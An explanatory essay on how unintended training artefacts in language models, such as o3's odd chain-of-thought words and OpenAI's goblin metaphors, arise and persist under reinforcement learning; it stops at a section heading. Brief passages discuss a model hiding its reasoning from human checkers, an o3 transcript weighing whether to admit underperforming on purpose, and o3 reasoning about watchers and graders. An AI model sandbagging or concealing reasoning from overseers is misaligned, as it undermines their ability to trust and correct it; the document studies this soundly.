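# How unintended training artefacts in language models become functionally useful

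## What the question is, and the terms it needs

Training gives a language model many patterns that nobody asked for, called artefacts. Some appear in the text that the model writes, others only in the activity inside the network. One of the best-known examples comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Before o3 answers a question, it writes out a long stretch of working. Much of it is readable English, but words such as "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow" and "marinade" keep appearing where they make no ordinary sense. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, quotes a passage that runs "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats a few of the same words more than ten times.

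These words may be noise, or they may belong to a private vocabulary that has a function. They may also have begun as noise and acquired a use later during training. This last possibility applies to much more than o3's vocabulary, and testing it requires some care in defining what counts as a use.

### How a reasoning model is trained

A language model handles text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often whole words and sometimes fragments of them. To write one token, the model carries out a forward pass, in which the text so far goes through a stack of layers that produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the next pass begins. The number of layers is fixed, so a single pass can do only a limited amount of computation. Writing text lets the model do more, because later passes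 can use what earlier ones produced. The text that a model writes before its answer is its chain of thought. Later passes take all of it as input, including any nonsense, so "marinade" could in principle affect the answer even if it means nothing to a human reader.

The network's computation depends on its weights, the numbers in its layers that training adjusts in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would have made the correct token more probable. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue this process on a much smaller set of examples that show the kind of response they want.

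Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead has the model write several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failures less so. In its basic form, the program checks only the final answer, not whether the chain of thought made sense. OpenAI describes its own method only in outline, saying that the o-series models learned through reinforcement learning to produce a long internal chain of thought. During all these stages, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that researchers can later examine the model as it was when each copy was saved.

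### Spandrels, exaptations and vestiges

The terms for by-products that acquire uses come from evolutionary biology. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) criticised their colleagues' tendency to explain every feature of an organism as something natural selection had built for its present use. They took their counterexample from architecture. A dome mounted on rounded arches always leaves tapering triangular spaces between the arches, called spandrels. In St Mark's in Venice, each of the four spandrels holds a mosaic of an evangelist, and the mosaics fit so well that a visitor could think the arches were built to hold them. In biology, a spandrel is a by-product of some other change and has no function when it arises.

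Three years later, Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, named what a spandrel can become. They reserved "adaptation" for a feature that selection built for its current role. An exaptation is a feature that is useful now but evolved for another use, or for none, and co-option is its move into the new role. One of their examples goes back to Darwin. A young mammal's skull bones are still unfused at birth, which helps it through the birth canal and may even be indispensable. But young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of an egg, also have unfused skull bones, so the trait cannot have evolved for mammalian birth.

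On the account that Gould and Vrba discuss, feathers already had a function, insulation, before birds used them to fly. Their example of a feature that began with no function is the female spotted hyena's genitals, which look almost exactly like the male's. Hyenas inspect each other's genitals when they meet, and Hans Kruuk, the leading authority on the species, concluded that the female organs had evolved for this ceremony. Gould and Vrba suggested instead that selection favoured large, dominant females, that high levels of male hormones produced the size and dominance, and that the same hormones produced the organs as a side effect. Hyenas later used the organs in the ceremony, and selection could then refine them for it. Hormone measurements fitted this proposal, since female spotted hyenas had as much androgen in their blood as males did, while females of two related species had much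 less than their males. Gould and Vrba admitted, however, that the ceremony could have come first and the hormones second.

A vestige, unlike a spandrel, is what remains of a part that once did a job. Gould and Lewontin's example is the tiny forelimb of *Tyrannosaurus*, a shrunken version of limbs that worked well in its ancestors. They said the animal presumably used its forelimbs for something, but no such use would explain why the limbs had become so small. A possible counterpart in language models is vestigial reasoning, text that was once associated with reward and persists although the answer no longer depends on it.

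Biologists have never agreed on how much of the 1979 critique was right, and *The Elephant and the Spandrel* describes the dispute as one of the more bad-tempered in the field's recent history. One can borrow the terms without taking a side, but whether they suit language models is a separate question.

The terms from evolutionary biology suit RLVR very well in one respect. Natural selection acts on whole animals and RLVR acts on whole attempts, so in both cases a useless feature can spread because it occurs alongside useful ones. As in biology, showing that a model uses a pattern today does not show that training produced the pattern for that use.

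The comparison is weaker for how change happens. Natural selection requires a population of competing individuals, and mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful. Pretraining adjusts a single network, and at each step the algorithm calculates which way to change every weight to reduce the error. Reinforcement learning is a little closer to biology because it samples varied attempts and reinforces the more successful ones, but the attempts all come from the same weights, and their variation reflects what the model has already learned.

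A feature's history is easier to study in a language model than in an animal. Gould and Vrba conceded that this history is harder to establish than the feature's present use, and they could only hope for the right fossil, such as a small running dinosaur with feathers. A laboratory that kept its checkpoints has saved versions of the model from throughout training. It can also retrain the model from the start with the pattern blocked, which biologists cannot do with evolution.

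### Six causes and a possible sequence

In a post, 1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange text in chains of thought and, for most of them, predicts the effect of removing the text or changing the task. More than one of these causes can apply at once.

| Cause | The idea | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| New better language | The odd words carry meaning and make reasoning more compact or efficient | Removing them hurts a great deal; their frequencies follow the same statistical law as words in human languages |
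| Spandrels | The odd words happened to accompany good reasoning, and reward strengthened both | Removing them hurts a little or not at all |
| Context refresh | A run of filler puts distance between the model and a stale line of thought | The words come in large chunks; removing them hurts somewhat; models with tools produce fewer of them |
| Deliberate obfuscation | The model hides its reasoning from human readers | More odd words on tasks where a human is likely to be checking |
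| Natural drift | Nothing holds the wording to human language, so it wanders | Penalising non-human language costs nothing in performance |
| Conflicting shards | Two learned routines become active together and garble the output | Odd words mainly on untypical questions, with no great increase over training |

1a3orn offers one word count, and it is evidence against obfuscation. "Marinade" is 8,344 times as frequent in o3's reasoning about dull science puzzles as in ordinary human text, but only 6,943 times as frequent in its reasoning about alignment puzzles, where a model with something to hide would have more reason to hide it. Drift cannot be the full explanation if keeping a model to human language hurts its performance, as 1a3orn believes it does. A reader of the post gave the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which rewarded its R1 model for keeping its reasoning in one language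 and saw performance fall slightly.

The argument for spandrels is based on how crudely RLVR assigns credit. 1a3orn compares the model to an athlete who wins some big games in red socks and then keeps wearing red socks to big games. If a successful attempt contains a good step followed by a stumble and a repeated word, training makes the stumble more probable as well as the good step.

One of the transcripts does look like context refresh. The model is stuck on whether to admit that it underperformed on purpose. It repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes that it is going insane, then writes "Let's step back" and returns to the question. A single transcript cannot show that the babble helped. The two hypotheses are also hard to tell apart without a lot of data, because their predictions about removal, "a little or not at all" and "somewhat", are so similar.

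At the end of the post, 1a3orn suggests that several causes might act in turn. Strange tokens could start as spandrels. Training might later reinforce them because they happen to refresh the context, and another accident might then make them part of efficient reasoning. The correct explanation would then resemble a phase diagram, which shows when a substance is solid, liquid or gas, except that its regions would show which cause dominates at each point in training. This idea can be called the "phase hypothesis".

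Bronson Schoen, a co-author of the study that published the o3 transcripts, made a similar guess at about the same time. First, some mixture of processes, perhaps including vestigial reasoning, produces the repetitions and unnatural usages. These are sometimes useful, and the model learns to exploit them later in reinforcement learning. The words end up sometimes relevant to the context and sometimes incoherent, with shifting meanings that only sometimes come close to standard English. Schoen would be very surprised if the words never carried meaning, because a phrase like "disclaim illusions of" something is often nearly readable.

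Both proposals say that the artefacts start out useless and become useful later. In 1a3orn's version the process ends in efficient reasoning, while in Schoen's it ends in something much messier. Both authors call their proposals speculation, and neither supported the order of events with measurements from successive checkpoints.

### Dependence and benefit

Saying that a pattern "became useful" can mean that the model depends on it or that the model benefits from it. A trained model depends on a pattern if removing the pattern makes it perform worse. It benefits from the pattern if it performs better than a model trained the same way but with the pattern blocked from the start. People often measure dependence but talk about benefit, partly because testing for dependence requires only one finished model, while testing for benefit requires two training runs.

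A model can depend heavily on a feature that barely improves its performance. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained language models of about 120 million weights, tiny by current standards, on 30 billion tokens each. One model was trained on text that always began with a special marker, the start token. Its loss, a measure of error in predicting the next token, was 2.69. When the researchers removed the marker from the finished model's input, the loss rose to 7.56. This is like going from choosing among about 15 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 1,900. But another model, trained without a fixed marker at the front, reached a loss of 2.70, so the marker had improved the result by 0.01 at most.

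Developers insert the start token on purpose, so it is not itself an artefact. The model without a fixed start token used whatever token came first as a substitute, directing much of its attention (the operation that draws information from earlier tokens) there. The experiment shows that a network can come to depend on something it could have done without, but it does not show that the attention pattern is unnecessary.

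Dependence in one model also does not imply dependence in another. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the start token from two much larger published models. The loss of Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 2.66 to 2.79, and that of Mistral-7B fell from 2.44 to 2.39.

In biology, an organism can come to depend on a molecule without benefiting from it. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* describes how a spare molecule with no function may, by chance, be able to do part of the work of a molecule that has one. Each can then compensate for the other, so mutations degrade both, and in some cases the organism ends up needing the two together. It has gained a working part and an "accidental dependency" without its fitness rising at any point. The general process is called constructive neutral evolution, and *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* likens it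 to a ratchet that turns one notch with each new dependency.

A pattern could also, in principle, help a model learn something and then become unnecessary. A removal test on the final model would then show no effect, even though the pattern had helped during training.

Applied to o3's vocabulary, the phase hypothesis has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that models come to depend on words that once did nothing for them. Removal experiments provide evidence about this version. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports a large drop in accuracy when models keep only the legible parts of their reasoning, though some of the drop may occur because the model is given a kind of text it would never have written itself. The stronger version adds that the words made the model better than the same training would have made it without them. No removal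 experiment on a finished model can establish that.

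## Where unintended patterns come from

Both versions of the phase hypothesis begin with a pattern that has no use yet, so training must first produce one. Some patterns come from human text, as "wait" largely does. Researchers have documented stranger patterns with four other origins: an unlucky draw during sampling, a reward that doesn't depend on how the reasoning is worded, a reward for style that has effects outside its intended setting, and supervised training on the reasoning itself.

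### Unlucky draws

Because software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, it will occasionally draw a very improbable one. A modern model's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, and at any given point nearly all of them would be nonsense. Each has a tiny probability, but these probabilities add up, and a long chain of thought involves many draws. If the nonsensical tokens together had a probability of only 1 in 100,000 at each step, a response of 20,000 tokens would still contain at least one about 18% of the time.

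*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes such accidents in a small reasoning model from the American company Zyphra. It defines gibberish as a brief episode of seemingly random tokens from which the reasoning recovers. In one example, the model is counting brackets in a formula. It writes "Then outer parentheses", produces a stray Chinese character, and continues with "might not be needed". In other examples the stray token is a placeholder, a vocabulary entry that developers had left unused. The definition excludes repetition loops, so it would not cover the worst of o3's babble.

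To find the cause, the Zyphra team stopped the model at each suspicious token and looked at the alternatives. The most probable token was a sensible continuation, most often "the". The three most probable tokens typically had a combined probability of about 0.7, leaving about 0.3 for the rest of the vocabulary. The team concluded that the odd token was one of many improbable tokens and had been sampled by chance. Uncertainty was also higher than usual in these responses before the odd token appeared, perhaps because the problems were hard.

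The team's rule for detecting gibberish came from Meta, whose researchers describe it in *CWM* (2025), their report on a 32-billion-weight model for writing code. The rule flags a token if it meets two conditions:

- its number in the vocabulary is above 100,000;
- the natural logarithm of its probability is below −ln(128,256) − 2.

Meta's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and rarer tokens generally have higher numbers, so the first condition selects rare tokens. If all tokens were equally likely, each would have a log-probability of −ln(128,256). Subtracting 2 from this log-probability divides the probability by about 7.4, so the second condition selects tokens with a probability below about 1 in 950,000.

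In the worst available ZAYA1 checkpoint, the rule flagged 19.9% of responses. A filter called min-p, which removes every token less than one hundred-thousandth as probable as the most probable token, reduced this to 0.1%. Much of this drop is expected, because the filter removes nearly all the tokens that the rule catches. With ZAYA1's larger vocabulary, the rule's cut-off of 2 below the uniform log-probability catches only tokens with less than about 1 chance in 2 million. The result shows that the filter can stop these accidents with little computation. It does not cover nonsense that the model produces with high probability, because the rule would not flag it.

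Training could make accidental tokens probable. Washbourne and colleagues found that training was likely to reinforce gibberish when it appeared in successful responses, even though the text after it mostly continued without reference to it. Meta's researchers found that gibberish becomes rarer at the beginning of reinforcement learning because it usually lowers the reward, but can increase later as training reinforces attempts that succeed despite containing it. They saw this especially in software engineering tasks, where an attempt could run to 128 turns and 131,000 tokens. This may be because long attempts give accidents more opportunities to occur alongside a success.

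Meta's researchers discarded every attempt that contained a flagged token, and report that this prevented any increase. Washbourne and colleagues considered the rule too imprecise to use in training. They instead recommend applying min-p while the model generates its attempts, and telling the training software which tokens min-p removed, so that generation and training use the same probabilities.

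An aggressive filter could also remove useful tokens, since improbable tokens can be useful. In a sample response from *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), a method based on min-p kept improbable uses of "wait" and "then", which opened new lines of reasoning, but filtered out improbable uses of "we", "also" and "that". The removed words are ordinary, so the filter was separating likely continuations from unlikely ones rather than removing gibberish.

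Random sampling could have produced o3's first "marinade", but reinforcement or some other process must have made the word thousands of times more frequent than in human text.

### Reasoning text that nobody checks

RLVR in its basic form rewards only the final answer, so nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning close to human language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, turned this observation into theorems. They treat a model π as a probability distribution over pairs of a chain of thought z and an answer y, given a prompt x. They compare it with P, the distribution of what people would write, which nobody can calculate but which they assume exists. Language drift is then:

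LD(π) = E_x [ Σ P(z, y | x) · ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ]

The sum covers every possible pair of reasoning and answer, and E_x averages over the prompts people would write. The quantity inside the brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

KL divergence is not symmetrical. In the direction used here, it becomes large when the model gives very little probability to something a person might write, but it is much less sensitive to strange text that the model adds. If a model wrote exactly like a person half the time and produced gibberish the other half, the divergence would be at most ln 2, or about 0.69. It would be infinite for a model that wrote flawless English but could never produce one particular sentence that a person might write.

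Sullivan and Koller prove in Theorem 1 that RLVR permits unlimited drift. They represent RLVR as a series of checkpoints in which the expected reward never falls. They imagine a model that always writes the reasoning a person would be least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be correct. Blending more and more of this model into the original makes the drift grow without limit but never lowers the reward, because the answers only get better.

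Supervised fine-tuning can cause only a finite amount of drift (Theorem 2). Its examples include the reasoning, so a model that gave that text almost no probability would have a large training error. But the limit depends on the examples and the starting model, and it may be very high. Examples full of odd words will teach the model to write odd words. Sullivan and Koller accept that a supervised run could drift further than an RLVR run on the same task, and that RLVR permits drift without necessarily causing it. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

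Under Theorem 3, any limit on drift can be loosened to allow a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot limit drift without limiting performance, and suggest that this may explain why DeepSeek's reward for consistent language made its model slightly worse.

The theorem does not show that the reasoning has to change, because the drift measure includes the answer. The best possible model in the proof always gives the most likely correct answer, so it assigns zero probability to the other answers people sometimes give. This makes its drift infinite regardless of its reasoning.

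For example, suppose a question has two possible answers, and people choose the right one 90% of the time, whatever working they have written. A model writes its working exactly as people do, but may choose the right answer more often. If it is wrong one time in ten, its drift is 0. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, its drift is about 0.37, and at one time in a million it is about 1.06. The drift keeps rising as errors become rarer, even though the model's working still matches people's.

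Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it still counts as language drift. They say that on a problem people usually get wrong, a model that kept to human reasoning would have to follow incorrect reasoning with correct answers, so the meaning of the reasoning must have changed. They overlook that people occasionally solve hard problems, and that a model could learn to write these rare correct solutions much more often. Its distribution would move far from the human one, but a person could still read every line. The theorem therefore does not establish that good performance requires unreadable reasoning. It also does not show how much reward a model would lose under a given limit on drift, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the theorem experimentally.

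The experiment addresses another hypothesis, that drift in a model's writing is a side effect of learning something new. If a model can already solve a task after pretraining alone, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can make its existing behaviour more reliable. If it has to discover new behaviour, it may also pick up new ways of writing.

Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times with supervised fine-tuning, using different random seeds. They then cut the chains of thought at ten points, from the start to nine-tenths of the way through, and had three other small models guess the answer from each fragment without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In a further test, other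 runs of the same model, trained by the same method with different seeds, made the guesses.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After supervised fine-tuning | Legibility to other models, RLVR minus supervised | Legibility to sibling runs, RLVR minus supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.32 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.17 | −0.09 |
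| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.63 | +0.02 | +0.56 |

A negative difference means that the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow. The base models tended to answer a question and then invent more questions, so the first column of accuracies counts a response as correct if either its first or last answer was correct. The reward counted only the last answer, and about two-thirds of Qwen's gain from RLVR came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and they were the only models whose reasoning became less legible under RLVR than under supervised training. When Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy, the differences in legibility to other models hardly changed. The differences for sibling runs changed more, and Qwen's fell from +0.56 to +0.39, but all three kept their signs.

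If the odd wording were a new, more efficient language that RLVR led every run towards, sibling runs should have understood each other well. For Llama and Gemma, they understood each other less well than the supervised runs did, which suggests that chance played a large part in how the wording developed. The runs could still have developed different languages that are equally efficient.

The experiment is still weak evidence for the hypothesis about new tasks. It compares RLVR with supervised training, not with the base model, so some of the gap may come from supervised training making the text tidier. The contrast between familiar and new tasks also depends on one model, Qwen, which differs from the other two in more ways than its starting accuracy.

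The drift was also mild. A Llama model trained with RLVR, asked about the price of grooming a dog, wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100" but still reached the right answer. Another of its solutions contains the line "2 - 25 = 23", which is wrong as written but gives the correct number of jewels. Both solutions are easy to follow, unlike "illusions overshadow illusions". The chain of thought also still affected the models' answers. When Sullivan and Koller replaced it with one of similar length from another question, the probability of the original answer fell substantially.

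### A reward that spread

A reward can also favour a pattern without its designers noticing. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look alarming until it became much larger with GPT-5.4.

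ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its responses mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as ChatGPT's other responses did.

The instruction explained some of this, but OpenAI also examined the training. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score responses with creature words higher than responses to the same task without them. Nobody had intended to reward goblins, but they were common enough in the playful style that a reward aimed at the style favoured them too.

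OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the instruction. They remained far more common under the Nerdy personality. The model uses the same weights in both settings, so an update made in one can change its behaviour in the other.

OpenAI describes how the habit could then reinforce itself. Rewarding playfulness makes the creature words more common in the model's attempts. Developers use some of those attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the model learns the words again from its own output. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

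OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction not to mention them in Codex, its coding tool. This fits the explanation that the habit had passed into the training data. Training the same model with and without the reward would be a stronger test, but OpenAI does not describe one.

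The goblins appeared in answers, where a reward for style could act on them directly. The same process would not by itself explain o3's vocabulary, because a reward that checks only whether an answer is right does not directly favour words like "marinade". But the second half of the loop, in which a model learns from its own earlier text, could carry odd words in a chain of thought from one training stage or model to the next. Some commentators suspect that this is why GPT-5 also wrote about "illusions" in its reasoning, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

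### Supervised training and o3's repetitions

OpenAI trained o3 in several stages, so we can ask at which stage its strange language appeared. Capabilities training came first and used reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding and science. Safety training followed and, according to OpenAI, included deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety policies before it answers. Part of this method is supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning text itself.

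Bronson Schoen, whose guess about the order of events appeared earlier, later got access to checkpoints from before the safety training. In March 2026, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published an analysis of them on OpenAI's alignment research blog, studying how the model reasons about who might be grading or watching it. Early in capabilities training, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in this reasoning. As training continued, it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to a grader or overseer outside the scenario it had been given.

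This evidence comes from successive checkpoints, which the earlier proposals lacked, and shows words changing meaning during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The changes were hard to detect because a word like "scoreboard" looks normal. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read a great many transcripts to find them, whereas comparing word counts with ordinary web text is enough to pick out "disclaim" or "illusions". Their analysis does not measure whether the new meanings helped the model solve problems.

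The more conspicuous words were also present by then. According to a summary of an interview with Schoen in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, "vantage", "illusions", "marinade" and similar words increased sharply during capabilities training. They increased faster on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, than on alignment tasks. Schoen quoted a passage from this stage in the comments on *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, the version of the analysis on the forum LessWrong. The passage contains the phrase "overshadow parted illusions" in the middle of an argument that a patient reader can more or less follow.

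The early transcripts did not have the same extreme repetition of words like "disclaim" and "illusions". Schoen had attributed all of o3's degraded language to capabilities training. After seeing the earlier checkpoints, Schoen concluded that safety training was largely responsible for the repetition, and suspected the supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text in particular.

This is a problem for Schoen's own version of the phase hypothesis, in which the model learns to use the repetitions during reinforcement learning. If the extreme repetitions appeared only after capabilities training, the model cannot have learned to use them during that training. The hypothesis could still be right about individual odd words, which were present early enough, or about any reinforcement learning during the safety stage.

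It is unclear why fine-tuning on reasoning would produce repetition. One possibility is a loop like the one behind the goblins, where the examples already contained some of the odd words and training on them made the words more probable. The checkpoint comparison cannot test this. The repetition also does not imply that o3 had learned to hide its reasoning. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* points out that text can be ugly and still reveal what a model is doing. In one set of tests, observers could monitor o3 through its reasoning better than they could monitor Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning is much easier to read.

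Other commentators replied that Schoen's finding leaves the main question open. They were willing to believe that safety training had caused the loops, but said o3's reasoning before that stage was harder to read than that of any other model they had examined, including R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of reasoning. They suggested that o3 may have had an unusual starting point or a fault in its reinforcement learning. Schoen agreed that the checkpoints do not prove that supervised fine-tuning must damage legibility.

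Schoen still thinks that word meanings drift by default when reward depends only on outcomes, and that models with readable reasoning have probably had some training that kept it readable. The critics objected that this is almost impossible to refute, because companies rarely disclose such training and any readable model could have had it. The o3 checkpoints are good evidence of when the repetitions appeared, but several parts of training changed between those checkpoints and the finished model, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

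## Why training keeps patterns that do nothing

An odd word that has entered a model's reasoning can survive reinforcement learning, and even spread, without helping the model. A popular explanation is 1a3orn's comparison with an athlete's lucky red socks. It correctly describes what a single successful attempt does, but it leaves out the failures, and most of the effect disappears once we count them. Useless patterns survive and spread for other reasons.

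### How one update works

Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. It compares a group of G attempts at the same question, each with a reward R, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

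In its basic form, the method then changes the weights θ by

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ_i A_i · Σ_t ∇ ln π(v_it | h_it)

Here v_it is token number t of attempt i, h_it is all the text before it, and π is the probability that the model gives to v_it after h_it. ∇ ln π is the direction in which the weights must move to make the token more probable, and η sets the step size. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, so the formula does not distinguish the decisive step of a proof from a stray "marinade".

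If four of eight attempts succeed, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If seven succeed, each success has an advantage of only 0.38 and the one failure has −2.65. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the update for one question is therefore equal to

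Δθ = η · σ · (average direction of the successes − average direction of the failures)

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and an attempt's direction is the sum of its ∇ ln π terms. Whatever the successes and failures have in common cancels out.

### What the lucky-socks account leaves out

Suppose a model reaches a point where it writes either "thus" or "hence". The choice doesn't affect the answer, which is right half the time. Eight attempts reach this point and four succeed. Because the advantages sum to zero, the net push towards "hence" is the number of successes that contain it minus the number of failures that do.

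| Successes with "hence" | Failures with "hence" | Net push on "hence" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | +2 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 |

The first two rows are equally likely, and so are the last two, so the pushes average to zero over many groups. Similarly, an athlete who wins half of all games regardless of which socks they wear will win and lose equally often in red socks.

The same result holds for any success rate and any number of tokens. Let V(h) be the average reward of attempts that reach the text h, and suppose this average is the same whichever token v comes next. Let b be a baseline, the amount that training subtracts from the reward, and suppose it does not depend on v either. The average contribution to the update at this point is then

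Σ_v π(v | h) · (V(h) − b) · ∇ ln π(v | h) = (V(h) − b) · ∇ Σ_v π(v | h) = (V(h) − b) · ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because π · ∇ ln π equals ∇π. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. When rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't change the result, because if the reward is independent of the token, the advantage is too.

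Training changes a token's probability relative to the other tokens that could follow the same text. In 1a3orn's example of a good step followed by a stumble, the stumble may be more common in successes than in failures simply because the good step came first. But attempts that took the good step without stumbling succeeded at least as often, and training made their wording more likely too. On average, the stumble becomes more likely only if it leads to success more often than the other possible continuations.

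The forum post *A theory regarding the cause of strange words in the CoT* extends the lucky-socks idea by proposing that strange words receive increasingly strong reinforcement as the model's average reward rises. But under GRPO, each success receives weaker reinforcement as the success rate rises. Its advantage falls from +1 when four of eight attempts succeed to 0.38 when seven do. The post refers to PPO, an older method, but PPO also measures rewards against an estimate of what the model would normally achieve.

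### Drift and lock-in

A token's probability can change even when the average update to it is zero. Each group of attempts shifts it slightly up or down at random, and the next group starts from the new value. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is when selection does not act on it. The typical fluctuation is proportional to 1/√G, where G is the number of attempts in a group, and it disappears as the token's probability approaches 0 or 1. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about whole solutions. In its mathematical model, GRPO does not favour any correct solution over another, so noise shifts the language model among them until it settles on one or a few.

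*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a toy setting with three equally correct tokens. GRPO made one token dominant even when all three started with the same probability, while the total probability of a correct answer stayed high. The model then almost never sampled the other two, so training had almost no chance to make them more likely again.

The model in that experiment could also choose wrong tokens, which added a second force besides drift. Suppose two correct tokens have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and a wrong one has 20%. In a simple model with one adjustable score per token, the average update raises the scores of the correct tokens in proportion to 0.10 and 0.06. The more common token gains more, although neither is better. When some alternatives are worse, training therefore favours whichever good option is already ahead. A rare odd word is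 at a disadvantage until it becomes common, after which training favours it.

Drift alone is a poor explanation of o3's vocabulary. If a token's probability changes by zero on average, its average across many training runs stays where it began. So a token that starts at 1 in 100,000 and ends up either always used or never used will end up always used in only about 1 run in 100,000. There are many nonsensical tokens and many points in a text where one could become common, so drift might still produce a few. But they would be different tokens at different points, whereas o3 repeats the same few words across very different problems.

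Training is more likely to fix a useless pattern in place by chance when the baseline is too low. GRPO's baseline is the average reward for the whole question. Suppose a model solves a question half the time, but 98% of the time once it has found the key step. After that step, nearly every token it writes receives a positive advantage, which makes the token more likely to appear again, and the failures that would make it less likely are rare. The average update to a useless token is still zero, because a rare token's probability rises a lot when the model writes it and falls slightly whenever the model writes something else.

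In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied this behaviour, which they call "committal". They gave a simple learner two options, worth 1 and 0, and set the baseline at −1, so that even the worthless option looked better than expected. Changing a baseline doesn't alter the average update, which here favoured the better option. Yet the learner became stuck on the worthless option in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs at three increasing step sizes.

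These figures probably overstate the risk for GRPO. Chung and colleagues used natural policy gradient, which takes much larger steps when it samples a rare option. They proved a more favourable result for the ordinary policy gradient. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later showed that even natural policy gradient reaches the best option if the baseline is the current average reward, because the updates become less aggressive. GRPO's baseline approximates that average at the start of an attempt, but not in the middle of one.

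A model can also become so reliable that training stops changing its wording. If all eight attempts at a question succeed, every advantage is zero and the question causes no update. At a 95% success rate, all eight attempts succeed in 66% of groups. Bay and Yearick estimated from recorded success rates on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, that 44% of groups of eight would be entirely right or entirely wrong. On questions the model has mastered, the reward does not remove a useless phrase, although updates from other questions can still change it.

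### Habits that spread through shared weights

The derivation assumes that the model can adjust its output at each point in a text separately. But the same weights are used in every context, so a habit learned in one can spread to others, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's goblins. If "wait" helps a model catch errors on hard problems, training can make it more common on easy problems too. If the extra word does no harm on the easy problems, training on them doesn't push against it on average.

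Part of the lucky-socks account could still be right if some of the weights that help a model to reason well also make it more likely to write "illusions". Strengthening the good reasoning would then make the word more common as a by-product, or spandrel, even if the word never helped. Unlike separate drift at each point, a shared cause could explain why the same few words appear across so many problems. Nobody has yet shown that o3's words share weights with its useful reasoning.

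### Random rewards and biased updates

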